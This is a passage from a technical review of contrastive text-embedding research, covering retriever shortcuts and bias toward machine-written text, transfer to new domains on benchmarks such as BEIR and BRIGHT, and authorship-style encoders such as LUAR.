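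Another test replaced the answer sentence with one that mentioned the subject but not the answer. The retrievers trained on labelled queries generally scored the document with the answer higher, but self-supervised Contriever tended to score it lower. Fayyaz and colleagues attribute this to Contriever's training pairs. Two random spans from an article about a game often share its name, but one rarely contains a question that the other answers, so the contrastive task does little to train the encoder to recognize answers.

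The last test combined several shortcuts. One document repeated the name twice and added a sentence that mentioned it without giving the answer. The other contained the answer sentence between two blocks of four unrelated sentences. Of 250 questions, Contriever chose the document with the answer for 1, and the best retriever, ReasonIR-8B, chose it for 20. A language model did worse when the researchers gave it a similar short document with a false answer than when they gave it no document.

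This is a worst case, and pooling may explain much of it. Suppose a retriever averages the vectors of nine sentences of equal length, where the sentence containing the answer would score 0.8 alone and each of the others would score 0.1. The whole document scores only about 0.18, so a short passage on the right subject outranks it even with a score of 0.5. When an encoder compresses a document into one vector, that vector can accurately reflect that most of the document is irrelevant while obscuring the sentence that answers the query.

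Pooling doesn't explain the preference for early sentences as easily, because averaging gives every position the same weight. Fayyaz and colleagues cite earlier work that found this preference in other models, where it appeared during contrastive pre-training and grew with training on MS MARCO.

### Preference for machine-written text

In 2024, Dai and colleagues reported in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content* that dense retrievers tend to rank passages reworded by a language model above the human-written originals. A retriever that responded only to meaning would have no such preference.

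Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, reproduced this result with passages reworded by Meta's language model Llama 2. They ranked the human and machine versions together, scored each set separately, and expressed the difference as a percentage of the average score, so negative values favour machine text. For the top result, Contriever trained only on self-supervised pairs preferred human text, scoring +19.9 on scientific claims and +17.7 on Natural Questions. After training on MS MARCO, it preferred machine text, scoring −25.5 and −22.6.

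*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to 13 retrievers and 14 datasets. Its measure is the share of human text in the top five results minus the share of machine text, with higher ranks counting more. It runs from −1 (all machine text) to 1 (all human text). The five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels favoured machine text in all 70 combinations of retriever and dataset, although some differences were not statistically significant.

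They also took three encoders that had not been trained on relevance labels and fine-tuned them on MS MARCO. The table shows the encoders' results averaged over the 14 datasets.

| Encoder and its original pairs | Average before | Datasets favouring machine text before | Average after | Datasets favouring machine text after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCSE, dropout (self-supervised) | +0.17 | 1 | −0.09 | 13 |
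| Contriever, crops (self-supervised) | +0.02 | 7 | −0.07 | 12 |
| E5, harvested pairs (weakly supervised) | −0.02 | 8 | −0.11 | 13 |

Both papers describe MS MARCO training as consistently pushing retrievers towards machine text, but some of their results show the opposite. On one dataset, Contriever's strong preference for machine text shrank from −0.27 to almost zero. In Xion and Nejdl's tests on Natural Questions, two retrievers trained on machine-generated queries scored below −90 before MS MARCO training and +7.4 and −5.3 after it. MS MARCO training therefore seems to replace varied and sometimes large preferences with a smaller but much more regular preference for machine text.

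Retrievers without a neural network can also favour human or machine text. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?*, tested BM25 and three other word-matching formulas. The formulas ranked human documents higher when people wrote the queries, and machine documents higher when GPT-4 reworded them. They give higher scores to wording that resembles the query's. SimCSE's preference for human text could have the same cause, since its training pairs share all their words and the test queries came from people, but neither team tested this.

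### Pretrained model or training pairs

*Perplexity Trap* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) argues that retrievers built on pretrained models like BERT keep a preference for predictable text from their word-prediction training. Machine-written text usually has low perplexity, meaning that a language model predicts its words well.

They had Llama 2 reword documents at several sampling temperatures. Sampling temperature controls how random a model's word choices are and is unrelated to the temperature in InfoNCE. Documents reworded at lower temperatures had lower perplexity and received higher scores from ANCE, a retriever trained on MS MARCO. The correlation between perplexity and score was stronger than −0.8 on three datasets. These correlations compare averages for each temperature, so they can be strong even if perplexity hardly affects the ranking of individual documents. Across about 58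 million query-document pairs, Huang, Bi and colleagues found correlations of only −0.02 to −0.03 between perplexity and score.

Wang, Dai and colleagues also estimated the effect of perplexity with a two-stage regression. The first stage predicts perplexity from whether a machine wrote the document, and the second predicts the retriever's score from that predicted perplexity. The estimated effect was negative and statistically significant in 10 of 18 combinations of retriever and dataset. But with a single yes-or-no predictor, the two stages reduce to a ratio:

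effect = (machine score − human score) / (machine perplexity − human perplexity)

Because all the terms are averages, the method attributes the whole difference in score to perplexity, even though machine rewording also changes length and word choice.

Their mathematical argument has a similar gap. They prove that the gradients of the word-prediction loss and the retrieval loss point in related directions, so a change that makes a text more predictable also raises its retrieval score. They assume, among other things, that a query and its relevant document have averaged vectors that point in exactly the same direction. The retrieval loss in the proof also contains only positive pairs, without the negatives that make the training contrastive.

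Xion and Nejdl tested the perplexity explanation by attaching BERT's word-prediction layer to trained retrievers. If the retrievers favored predictable text, they should usually give the version with lower perplexity the higher score. They did so in about half the pairs or fewer, and in only 42% for self-supervised Contriever on scientific claims. The word-prediction layer may fit poorly on an encoder that has changed since pretraining, so this test isn't decisive either. But SimCSE and Contriever also started from pretrained BERT, and SimCSE preferred human text on 13 of 14 datasets. Pretraining alone therefore can't explain a general preference for machine text.

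There is better evidence that retrievers favour machine-written text because of their training pairs. Huang, Bi and colleagues compared the MS MARCO passages marked as relevant with the rest of the collection, from which negatives usually come. The relevant passages had lower perplexity and slightly rarer words, and machine-written versions of passages differed from the human-written ones in the same two ways. A retriever that learns what relevant passages look like regardless of the query will therefore tend to favour machine-written text.

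To test this, they trained BERT on MS MARCO three times, changing only the negatives. In the first run, the negatives were passages marked as relevant to other queries, so positives and negatives had much the same style. The average preference was −0.02. Adding a hard negative from the whole collection for each query changed it to −0.10, and using only hard negatives gave −0.11. The pretrained model and the positives therefore can't explain the difference. The result also fits the earlier toy model, in which encoding style doesn't lower the loss if every text in the batch has that style. But the first run also retrieved relevant passages less accurately, and hard negatives differ from ordinary ones in difficulty as well as style. The researchers therefore call relevance labels a plausible contributor rather than the only cause.

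Xion and Nejdl's experiments with the positives are consistent with this. Contriever favoured human text by 96.4 after fine-tuning on human-written passages from Natural Questions, but favoured machine text by 49.7 after fine-tuning on Llama 2's versions of the same collection. Other combinations gave weaker or mixed results, especially on the scientific claims. On balance, contrastive training can create a preference for machine text, depending mainly on how the positives differ from the negatives.

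### When an easy feature blocks a harder one

In these examples, an encoder uses a shortcut in addition to meaning. A more serious possibility is feature suppression, in which the encoder solves the contrastive task so well with an easy feature that it never learns a harder one. Chen et al. (2021) and Robinson et al. (2021) both described it.

An encoder trained with InfoNCE could learn to match words and then almost stop learning. In a batch of 64 pairs with a temperature of 0.05, an encoder that hasn't found a useful feature yet might give the positive a similarity only 0.1 higher than each negative's. The positive then gets about 10% of the probability, and the gradient of the loss with respect to its similarity has a magnitude of 17.9. If matching words alone increases the lead to 0.7, the positive gets more than 99.99% of the probability, and the gradient's magnitude falls to about 0.001.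 At that point the loss barely changes the encoder, even though the encoder might still need to learn that two differently worded sentences can mean the same thing.

The clearest evidence comes from images, where von Kügelgen and colleagues' encoders, when trained on small crops, learned the background colour but not the kind of object. The closest parallel in text is the inverse cloze task, in which Lee and colleagues' encoder did little better than BM25 when matching words was enough to find the passage. SimCSE with identical dropout masks may be another case. Neither text experiment used a probe to check whether the embeddings lacked the harder features or contained them with too little influence on similarity.

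The effect is milder in the work on machine-written text. In the theory of Huang, Bi and colleagues, a retriever's score is roughly the sum of a part for meaning and a part for surface features such as fluency, so surface features can change a ranking without removing the part for meaning. Consistent with this, they reduced five retrievers' preference for machine text by removing one direction from the embeddings, the average difference between the embeddings of machine and human versions. On five datasets, 10% to 67% of the original preference remained.

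A text encoder usually starts with many features from word-prediction pretraining, so contrastive training would have to weaken or overwrite those the contrastive task doesn't require. An image encoder trained from scratch may never learn such features. A shortcut that quickly brings the loss close to zero could even help preserve them in the text encoder, because the gradients would then be too small to change much else.

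## Transfer to new subject areas: sentence similarity and retrieval

An encoder that relies on shared words or familiar phrasing may do well on text like its training data and poorly on other subjects. Researchers test for this either zero-shot, using the encoder as it is, or after domain adaptation, in which they continue training it on unlabelled text from the new subject area. Self-supervised contrastive learning should suit domain adaptation because it can make training pairs from any unlabelled text, but its results there are mixed. In zero-shot search, results depend heavily on the pairs and texts used in training.

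### Sentence similarity and specialist tasks

Wang, Reimers and Gurevych compared several training objectives on specialist text. They trained BERT further on unlabelled sentences from each target area and tested it on four tasks. In the AskUbuntu task, the model ranks 20 candidate questions from a technical forum by their similarity to a user's question. In CQADupStack, it searches for duplicate questions in twelve forums, with about 39,000 candidates on average. In the Twitter task, it identifies tweets that paraphrase each other. In SciDocs, it uses a scientific paper's title to pick related papers from up to 30 titles.

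Two of the methods, SimCSE and contrastive tension, are contrastive and pair each sentence with itself. SimCSE does this through dropout, while contrastive tension trains two encoders and classifies each pair separately as matching or not. The other two methods use no negatives. One continues BERT's masked language modelling and averages the token vectors. The other is TSDAE, the team's own autoencoder. It deletes 60% of a sentence's words, encodes the rest as a single vector, and trains a decoder to rebuild the full sentence from that vector alone.

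For comparison, the team also trained each method on Wikipedia sentences and measured how well its similarity scores correlated with human ratings on STS-B. The STS-B column in the table therefore comes from different encoders than the other columns. The task scores are forms of average precision, which is higher when the correct items rank near the top.

| Method | STS-B | AskUbuntu | CQADupStack | Twitter | SciDocs | Average of the four tasks |
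|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSDAE | 66.0 | 59.4 | 14.5 | 73.0 | 74.0 | 55.2 |
| Masked language modelling | 47.3 | 54.3 | 11.7 | 70.8 | 74.6 | 52.9 |
| Contrastive tension | 73.9 | 56.3 | 13.3 | 72.5 | 67.6 | 52.4 |
| SimCSE | 73.8 | 55.9 | 12.4 | 68.5 | 65.7 | 50.6 |
| BM25 | – | 53.4 | 13.3 | 71.2 | 63.6 | 50.4 |
| BERT, no further training | – | 48.5 | 6.5 | 65.4 | 64.6 | 46.3 |

The contrastive methods lead clearly on STS-B but trail on the specialist tasks, where SimCSE scores barely higher than BM25. Masked language modelling's lead over SimCSE on the specialist tasks comes entirely from SciDocs, where it raised BERT's score by 10 points, compared with 1.1 for SimCSE. Both methods average 45.6 on the other three tasks.

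A possible reason is that related papers often have titles with different technical terms. A network trained to fill in missing words learns which terms occur together. Dropout pairs match each title only with itself, so they provide no direct evidence that two different titles are related. On AskUbuntu, BM25 had already selected the 20 candidates, so most of them share words with the question. Ranking them depends more on finer distinctions, and SimCSE did slightly better than masked language modelling.

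STS-B also measures something different from most practical tasks. Wang, Reimers and Gurevych point out that its sentences come mainly from news and image captions and require no specialist knowledge. It has about as many similar pairs as dissimilar ones, whereas a search engine has to find a few relevant texts among thousands or millions. The correlation also depends on how well an encoder ranks dissimilar pairs, but someone searching for kettles doesn't care whether a sentence about kettles is closer to one about trains or to one about tax law.

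TSDAE's lead calls for some caution because the team that developed the method also ran the tests. However, the team chose TSDAE's settings on STS-B, where it does comparatively badly, rather than on the specialist tasks, and averaged every result over five training runs.

### Pairs matter more than the loss

Other results from the same paper suggest that the contrastive loss was not what limited SimCSE's performance. An off-the-shelf encoder trained with a contrastive loss on labelled entailment pairs averaged 52.0 on the four tasks. It scored higher than SimCSE, even though that training included no text from the target areas and SimCSE's did. An encoder trained with the same kind of loss on labelled pairs from the target area scored 87.9 on SciDocs, compared with SimCSE's 65.7.

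The team also combined unlabelled text from the target area with general labelled data, namely entailment pairs and STS-B ratings. An encoder trained only on the general labelled data averaged 52.3. The table shows the results of adding training on target text before or after training on the labelled data.

| Method used on the target text | Target text first, labelled data second | Labelled data first, target text second |
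|---|---|---|
| TSDAE | 56.5 | 54.2 |
| Masked language modelling | 55.9 | 51.1 |
| Contrastive tension | 53.0 | 52.9 |
| SimCSE | 52.4 | 51.2 |

SimCSE training on the target text added almost nothing when done before training on the labelled data, and did slight harm when done after. Masked language modelling gained 3.6 points over the labelled data alone when done before, but lost 1.2 when done after. The loss fits the fact that predicting words doesn't train the network to produce useful cosine similarities. When labelled training comes last, it can repair the similarities while keeping much of the new vocabulary.

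On most of the tasks, scores stopped improving after adaptation on about 10,000 unlabelled sentences. The exception was CQADupStack, whose twelve forums cover subjects as different as physics and WordPress.

### Latin and Greek

A newer comparison of SimCSE with TSDAE is more favourable to contrastive training. De la Selle applied both methods to the Latin and Ancient Greek models to find biblical borrowings. The test set has 2,936 sentences by Augustine, Jerome and Athanasius with expert-verified borrowings. De la Selle split the problem into detection (deciding whether a sentence borrows from the Bible) and retrieval (finding the passage it borrows from).

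TSDAE did best at detection when trained on a large collection of similar text, while SimCSE did best at retrieval. Both outperformed general multilingual encoders, as well as Latin encoders that other researchers had trained on labelled examples of borrowing. The SimCSE encoders still worked when de la Selle applied them to works and authors outside their training data.

The geometry of the embeddings may explain why the methods have different strengths. SimCSE made the embeddings much less anisotropic, meaning more evenly spread across directions, while TSDAE made them more anisotropic. De la Selle notes that TSDAE's loss does not directly constrain the cosine similarity between two sentences. Retrieval ranks passages by that similarity, so a more even spread should help it.

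But TSDAE beat SimCSE at finding duplicate forum questions, which is also retrieval, so the geometry can't be the whole explanation. The starting models also differed, since BERT had been trained on little text from some of the technical forums, while de la Selle's models already specialised in Latin or Greek. SimCSE may work better when pretraining has already covered the subject and the embeddings mainly need rearranging. De la Selle's results also come only from Christian prose full of biblical quotations, in which 23% to 50% of the sentences contain a borrowing.

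### How BEIR measures search

Most evidence on zero-shot search comes from BEIR, a 2021 benchmark. Izacard and colleagues describe it as 18 datasets covering nine tasks, such as fact checking and citation prediction. Most of the datasets have no training queries, so a retriever has to learn from other data. Papers usually report two metrics on the 15 datasets that anyone can download.

Recall@100 is the share of a query's relevant documents that appear among the first hundred results, in any order. The other metric, nDCG@10, considers only the first ten results and gives more credit for higher ranks. If each document is either relevant or irrelevant, a relevant one at rank i earns

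1 / log₂(i + 1)

A relevant document earns a credit of 1 at rank 1, 0.63 at rank 2 and nothing at rank 11. The metric adds up these credits and divides the sum by the highest possible total for that query.

The two metrics can rank retrievers differently. Suppose a query has two relevant documents. A retriever that places them at ranks 2 and 40 has a Recall@100 of 100 but an nDCG@10 of 39. A second retriever that places them at ranks 1 and 150 has a Recall@100 of 50 and an nDCG@10 of 61. A person reading the first page of results would prefer the second retriever. Izacard and colleagues care more about recall, because a slower, more accurate model can reorder the first hundred results but can't recover a document that isn't among them.

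### Search without labelled queries

Contriever, trained only on text crops and tested zero-shot, had higher recall than BM25 on 11 of the 15 datasets. Four of those differences are less than a point, though, and BM25 has the higher average recall, 63.6 against 60.1. BM25 also has the higher nDCG@10 on 12 datasets. The table gives the nDCG@10 scores that Wang and colleagues report for several encoders trained without labelled queries. SimCSE and Contriever are self-supervised, while E5 is weakly supervised.

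| Search task | BM25 | SimCSE | Contriever | E5 (mid-sized) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID research (TREC-COVID) | 65.6 | 26.2 | 27.4 | 61.0 |
| Arguments (Touché-2020) | 36.7 | 8.9 | 19.3 | 16.9 |
| Fact checking (FEVER) | 75.3 | 21.1 | 68.2 | 63.4 |
| Scientific claims (SciFact) | 66.5 | 25.7 | 64.9 | 73.7 |
| Financial questions (FiQA) | 23.6 | 9.8 | 24.5 | 40.0 |
| Duplicate questions (Quora) | 78.9 | 78.0 | 83.5 | 85.7 |
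| Average of all 15 datasets | 41.7 | 20.3 | 36.0 | 42.9 |

SimCSE almost matches BM25 on Quora, where it compares one short question with another, but its overall average is less than half of BM25's. Training on pairs of identical sentences seems to prepare an encoder poorly for matching a short query with a longer document.

Izacard and colleagues attribute Contriever's lower nDCG@10 compared with BM25 mainly to two datasets, one on COVID research and Touché. These account for about two thirds of the gap, and without them BM25's lead shrinks from 5.7 points to 2.3. Touché has long documents, which dense retrievers perform poorly on. They suggest that Contriever did poorly on the COVID dataset because its training text predates the pandemic.

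Their own later results cast doubt on the new subject as a full explanation for Contriever's low COVID score. When they fine-tuned Contriever on MS MARCO's search queries, that score rose from 27.4 to 59.6. MS MARCO dates from 2016, so it can't have taught the encoder anything about the pandemic. More likely, Contriever had too little training in matching questions with passages that answer them, and the COVID queries exposed that weakness more than other datasets did. Its score on Touché rose much less, from 19.3 to 23.0.

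The mid-sized E5 encoder averaged 42.9 on BEIR, the first reported case of an encoder trained without labelled data beating BM25 on that benchmark. The large version averaged 44.2 and the small one 40.8. The mid-sized encoder beat BM25 on ten datasets and did worse on five, including FEVER, where exact word matches such as names are especially useful. It also did worse than Contriever on FEVER.

Some of these wins are zero-shot only in the sense that E5 was trained without labelled queries from the test datasets. Its training data often covered the same subject or even came from the same website. CQADupStack consists of questions from Stack Exchange forums, and Stack Exchange also supplied many of E5's training pairs. SciDocs tests whether a model can find the papers that a given paper cites, and the training pairs include papers linked by citations. E5's results are therefore good evidence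 that broad training data helps, but weaker evidence that an encoder can handle subjects absent from its training data.

### Broader text and a few labelled queries

Izacard and colleagues tested the effect of the breadth of the training text more cleanly with Contriever. They trained one version on Wikipedia and another on CCNet, a much more varied collection of web pages, and kept the loss, the method of making pairs and the pretrained model the same.

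| Training text | FiQA | Quora | Natural Questions | FEVER | Average of eight datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 16.3 | 75.4 | 17.7 | 64.5 | 33.0 |
| CCNet | 26.2 | 80.6 | 25.8 | 60.9 | 34.9 |
| Half of each | 23.3 | 79.1 | 18.6 | 64.1 | 34.7 |

Training on web pages from CCNet instead of Wikipedia raised the score on financial questions by nearly ten points. Wikipedia was better for FEVER, whose documents are Wikipedia articles. The documents in Natural Questions also come from Wikipedia, but training on web pages helped there, perhaps because the queries come from ordinary people using a search engine. The average changed by less than two points, so broader text mostly shifted the encoder's strengths between subjects. CCNet is also much larger than Wikipedia, which could explain part of the difference.

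Contrastive pretraining also makes later labelled training more effective. In one experiment, BERT and Contriever were fine-tuned on small sets of labelled queries from the test domain. The table shows nDCG@10 after this fine-tuning. For the last two columns, the models were first fine-tuned on MS MARCO.

| Dataset | Labelled queries | BM25, no training | BERT | Contriever | BERT with MS MARCO | Contriever with MS MARCO |
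|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 729 | 66.5 | 75.2 | 84.0 | 80.9 | 84.8 |
| NFCorpus | 2,590 | 32.5 | 29.9 | 33.6 | 33.2 | 35.8 |
| FiQA | 5,500 | 23.6 | 26.1 | 36.4 | 30.9 | 38.1 |

Contriever without MS MARCO training did better on all three datasets than BERT with it. For a firm with a few hundred or a few thousand labelled queries, training on self-supervised pairs therefore prepared a model better than training on a large labelled dataset from another domain. Contriever's embeddings contained more useful information about financial questions than one would expect from its zero-shot score of 24.5, and a little labelled data was enough to make that information usable. This resembles the difference between bias and sensitivity in classification.

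The advantage persists when all the labelled data come from outside the test datasets. After the same fine-tuning on MS MARCO, Contriever scored higher than BERT on all eight datasets compared, averaging 46.5 to BERT's 42.0. A version of Contriever with more training averaged 46.6 on the 14 BEIR datasets other than MS MARCO and beat BM25 on 12 of them.

Labelled contrastive training without such preparation can transfer badly. DPR, a retriever trained from BERT on labelled questions, scored 47.4 on Natural Questions, compared with 32.9 for BM25. But on scientific claims it scored 31.8 to BM25's 66.5, and it averaged 25.5 over the 14 datasets, compared with 43.0 for BM25. DPR was also trained with a contrastive loss, so such a loss alone doesn't make an encoder robust to a change of domain.

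These comparisons don't separate the effect of contrastive learning from the effect of training on more text. Contriever was trained for 500,000 more steps than plain BERT, on Wikipedia and web pages. A fairer baseline would be a BERT model trained for the same number of extra steps with masked language modelling, which did surprisingly well on the specialist sentence tasks.

### The contrastive stage in larger models

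Wang and colleagues measured the value of E5's contrastive pre-training stage by fine-tuning plain BERT on the same labelled data. The average retrieval score was 41.5 without this stage and 48.7 with it. The stage also raised the clustering score by 8.2 points, but it improved agreement with human similarity ratings by only 1.8 points.

Two years later, the same team tested whether much larger models still need this stage. *Improving Text Embeddings with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yang et al., 2024) compared XLM-R, a multilingual relative of BERT, with Mistral-7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model trained on next-word prediction. The team fine-tuned each model both with and without prior contrastive pretraining on harvested pairs. The fine-tuning used about 1.8 million examples, some labelled by people and some written by OpenAI's GPT models.

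| Model | Retrieval without the stage | Retrieval with the stage | All tasks without the stage | All tasks with the stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R (large) | 42.0 | 50.2 | 58.0 | 63.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 56.9 | 56.9 | 66.6 | 66.7 |

The extra training stage raised XLM-R's retrieval score by 8.2 points, close to BERT's gain of 7.2, but didn't improve Mistral-7B's. Wang and colleagues conclude that a language model trained on a huge amount of text already has good representations and needs only light fine-tuning. Their fine-tuning took fewer than 1,000 steps and trained only 42 million added parameters. Mistral-7B differs from XLM-R in size, design and training text, so it isn't clear which of these made the extra stage unnecessary. The Qwen3 encoders also start from a language model, but their training kept such a stage.

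The fine-tuning in both columns used InfoNCE, so the experiment tests only whether an additional contrastive stage helps, not whether large models need contrastive training at all. *LLM2VEC-GEN* (BehnamGhader, Adlakha and colleagues, 2026) reports results that come closer to showing how they perform without it. Its comparison includes Echo, which feeds a text to a language model twice and averages the vectors of the second copy, with no training. It also includes LLM2Vec, which lets every token draw on the whole text, trains the model briefly to predict masked words, and then applies self-supervised SimCSE. Both start from Qwen-3 models, and the scores come from the second English version of MTEB.

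| Qwen-3 model | Retrieval, Echo | Retrieval, LLM2Vec | Classification, Echo | Classification, LLM2Vec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 4.4 | 34.9 | 70.4 | 71.1 |
| 4 billion | 7.6 | 41.1 | 73.5 | 72.5 |
| 8 billion | 6.8 | 42.7 | 74.2 | 72.5 |

Retrieval improved by 30 to 36 points, while classification hardly changed, falling slightly for the two larger models. Gao and colleagues found the same pattern in BERT, where contrastive training raised similarity scores far more than classification accuracy. The large models apparently contain the information a classifier needs before any contrastive training, but their raw vectors are nearly useless for ranking by cosine similarity. SimCSE's share of the gain is uncertain, since LLM2Vec also changes the attention and trains the model to predict masked words.

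A strong pretrained model also helps less where it had little training text. Wang and colleagues tested their Mistral-7B encoder on MIRACL, a search benchmark in many languages. It beat the mid-sized Multilingual E5 encoder in English, 57.3 to 51.2, but lost in Hindi, 52.1 to 58.4. They attribute the difference to Mistral's mostly English training text. Multilingual E5 had two advantages in Hindi, a multilingual starting model and about a billion harvested pairs, and the test doesn't separate their effects.

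### How much public scores overstate transfer

As encoders have improved, their training data have also become more similar to the benchmarks. The Mistral-7B experiments show how much the choice of training data can affect the average BEIR score.

| Fine-tuning data for Mistral-7B | Average on 15 BEIR datasets |
|---|---|
| Generated examples only | 46.9 |
| Generated examples and MS MARCO | 52.2 |
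| MS MARCO only | 54.4 |
| Full mixture | 56.9 |

The full mixture includes training sets for HotpotQA, FEVER, Natural Questions and Quora, which are all BEIR test datasets, as is MS MARCO. The score of 56.9 therefore partly reflects tasks the model was trained on. Training on the full mixture raised the score by 4.7 points over training on the generated examples and MS MARCO. If the four newly added test tasks accounted for the whole gain, their scores would have had to rise by almost 18 points each. That is impossible for Quora, where other encoders already score in the high 80s. The other tasks therefore probably improved too, and training on test tasks likely inflated the average by less than five points.

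Even the encoder trained only on generated examples had some indirect exposure to the benchmark tasks. To get varied examples, Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to invent search tasks and showed it a few samples. These included finding documents that support or refute a scientific claim, as in SciFact; papers that cite a given paper, as in SciDocs; and a document with opposing arguments, as in ArguAna. The training set contained these kinds of task but no labelled data from the benchmarks.

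Copied test questions seem to be a smaller problem. The team searched its training data for exact matches with the test sets and found some everyday phrases and four questions from one dataset. The training data of Mistral-7B and GPT-4 isn't public, so the team couldn't search it.

Training on labelled data can also make an encoder worse on subjects the data doesn't cover. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the mid-sized E5 encoder on entailment pairs, MS MARCO and Natural Questions, its BEIR average rose from 42.9 to 48.7, but its scores fell from 40.0 to 36.4 on financial questions, from 63.4 to 58.2 on FEVER and from 21.1 to 19.0 on SciDocs. They suspect that the labelled data covered too few domains. The choice of labelled data also matters. Fine-tuning on the entailment pairs alone raised the average correlation with human similarity ratings from 69.5 to 81.1 but lowered the BEIR average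 from 42.9 to 38.3, so testing only sentence similarity would have missed the decline in retrieval.

### Search that requires reasoning

BRIGHT, a benchmark with questions from fields such as biology, physics, mathematics and programming, is further from most encoders' training data. Its relevant documents often share little wording with the question, and recognising them takes some reasoning. For example, the most useful document for a question about why pasta takes longer to cook in the mountains might explain vapour pressure without mentioning pasta or mountains.

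BehnamGhader and colleagues tried to close that gap by having the encoder represent a likely answer instead of the question. They had a language model answer 160,000 unlabelled questions and embedded each answer with a teacher model, LLM2Vec. They then added ten special tokens to the end of each question and trained only these tokens and two small output layers, keeping the language model's own weights fixed. The training objective was for the resulting embedding to match the teacher's embedding of the answer, and for the language model to be able to reconstruct the answer from the tokens' vectors. In use, the encoder doesn't write out an answer, so it needs only one pass over the question.

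| Qwen-3 model | MTEB retrieval, LLM2Vec | MTEB retrieval, LLM2Vec-Gen | BRIGHT, LLM2Vec | BRIGHT, LLM2Vec-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 34.9 | 38.3 | 14.0 | 15.6 |
| 4 billion | 41.1 | 39.8 | 15.7 | 18.8 |
| 8 billion | 42.7 | 43.3 | 14.9 | 20.2 |

BRIGHT is a harder benchmark, so low scores on it don't by themselves demonstrate poor transfer. Comparing encoders on the same benchmark is more informative. When LLM2Vec's base model grew from four to eight billion parameters, ordinary retrieval improved by 1.6 points but BRIGHT fell by 0.8. The larger model's extra ability thus didn't carry over to the embeddings on its own. Training the encoder to represent answers raised the larger model's BRIGHT score by 5.3 points and its ordinary retrieval score by only 0.6, so testing only on the standard benchmark would have missed most of the benefit.

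The added training uses no negatives and no contrastive loss, although its targets came from a contrastive teacher. The improvement therefore seems to come from making more use of what the model learned in pretraining. On BRIGHT, BehnamGhader and colleagues compared only encoders trained without labels, so these scores don't indicate how well encoders trained with labels could do.

### Longer embeddings on unfamiliar tasks

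A larger embedding can hold more information, but the extra information may not be useful in a new domain. In *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval*, Killingback, Rafiee and colleagues (2026) trained 13 models of different sizes from the BERT and newer Ettin families on labelled MS MARCO data. They gave each model embeddings of several lengths, up to 16 times the size of its token vectors. They measured a loss much like InfoNCE, in which the encoder has to pick the relevant document from among 256 random ones.

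On search tasks similar to the training data, the loss closely followed a simple formula:

L(D) = A / D^α + δ

Here D is the number of entries in the embedding, A and α describe how quickly the loss falls as D grows, and δ is the loss that remains however long the embedding is. For a BERT model of the usual size on one set of web queries, the fitted values are A = 96.42, α = 1.33 and δ = 0.342. The predicted loss is 0.72 with 64 entries, 0.36 with 768 and 0.34 with 4,096, so increasing the length beyond the usual 768 entries barely reduces the predicted loss for this model.

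The researchers also tried two less familiar tasks, matching legal questions with statutes and matching descriptions of a desired paper with abstracts. Longer embeddings still generally helped, but the results were erratic. For several BERT models, especially on the paper task, the loss began to rise again as the embeddings grew.

Killingback and colleagues suspect the cause is how they trained the BERT models, which learned partly by copying a larger model's relevance scores. A longer embedding can copy those scores more exactly, including patterns that suit only web search. The Ettin models were trained with the contrastive loss alone and showed no such rise, but they also had a newer design and different training queries, which included detailed instructions, so copying is only one possible cause. The team also chose each model's best checkpoint by its loss on the evaluation tasks themselves.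 A law firm without labelled questions of its own couldn't do this and might get worse results.

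## Transfer of writing-style representations across topics and genres

A linguist comparing an anonymous letter with a suspect's emails needs embeddings that stay close when one author changes subject and move apart when two authors write about the same subject. A search encoder should instead give similar embeddings to two texts on the same subject, whoever wrote them. Researchers train both kinds of encoder with similar contrastive losses and mainly change the training pairs.

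### Pairs by the same author

The earlier toy model, in which style takes up a share w of the embedding and topic the rest, shows how this reverses what the encoder learns. Suppose the anchor is a kettle review and the positive is the same author's post about tax law. The two match only in style, so their cosine similarity is w. A kettle review by someone with an unrelated style matches the anchor only in topic, so its similarity is 1 − w. The positive scores higher than this negative only if w is above one half, so the loss rewards encoding style and ignoring topic.

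However, if the positive is another kettle review by the same author, it scores 1 for any value of w, and a random text by someone else scores about 0. The encoder can then solve the task using topic alone. What it learns depends on which of an author's texts are paired and whose texts serve as negatives.

The author labels need no manual annotation, because forums and shops attach a username to every post. Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022), in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, call such training self-supervised for this reason. Strictly, it is supervised contrastive learning with author identity as the class label, since nobody could make these pairs from the text alone.

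### How LUAR represents an author

*Learning Universal Authorship Representations* (Rivera Soto, Miano et al., 2021) introduced LUAR, the best-known encoder of this kind. LUAR's main version was trained on comments from a million Reddit users who had each posted at least 100.

Every batch contains two collections of comments from each of 128 authors. The program takes 1 to 16 consecutive comments from each collection and cuts a random 32-token excerpt from each comment. A Sentence-BERT model turns each excerpt into a 768-dimensional vector. An attention layer combines information across these vectors, max pooling keeps the largest value in each position, and a linear projection reduces the result to 512 dimensions. For each collection, the same author's other collection is the positive, and the 254 collections by other authors are the negatives. The contrastive loss uses a temperature of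 0.01. Training updates the whole network, including the Sentence-BERT model, which was originally trained to encode meaning.

LUAR combines several comments because one short post contains little evidence of style. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization* (2026) applied LUAR, which was trained on Reddit, to blogs and measured AUC, the chance that a pair of texts by the same author scores higher than a pair by different authors (0.5 is guessing). LUAR's AUC was 0.76 with one post and 0.96 with five. TF-IDF, which compares word counts and gives rare words more weight, reached 0.54.

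### Transfer between Reddit, Amazon and fan fiction

Rivera Soto, Miano and colleagues trained separate encoders on Reddit comments, Amazon reviews and fan fiction, and tested each on all three without further training. The table shows how often the correct author ranked in the top eight results. The Amazon test has about 35,000 authors, so random guessing would succeed about 0.02% of the time.

| Tested on | Trained on Reddit | Trained on Amazon | Trained on fan fiction | TF-IDF, same domain |
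|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 65.6 | 23.7 | 12.1 | 10.3 |
| Amazon | 68.9 | 82.5 | 28.9 | 31.6 |
| Fan fiction | 41.6 | 36.4 | 50.9 | 31.4 |

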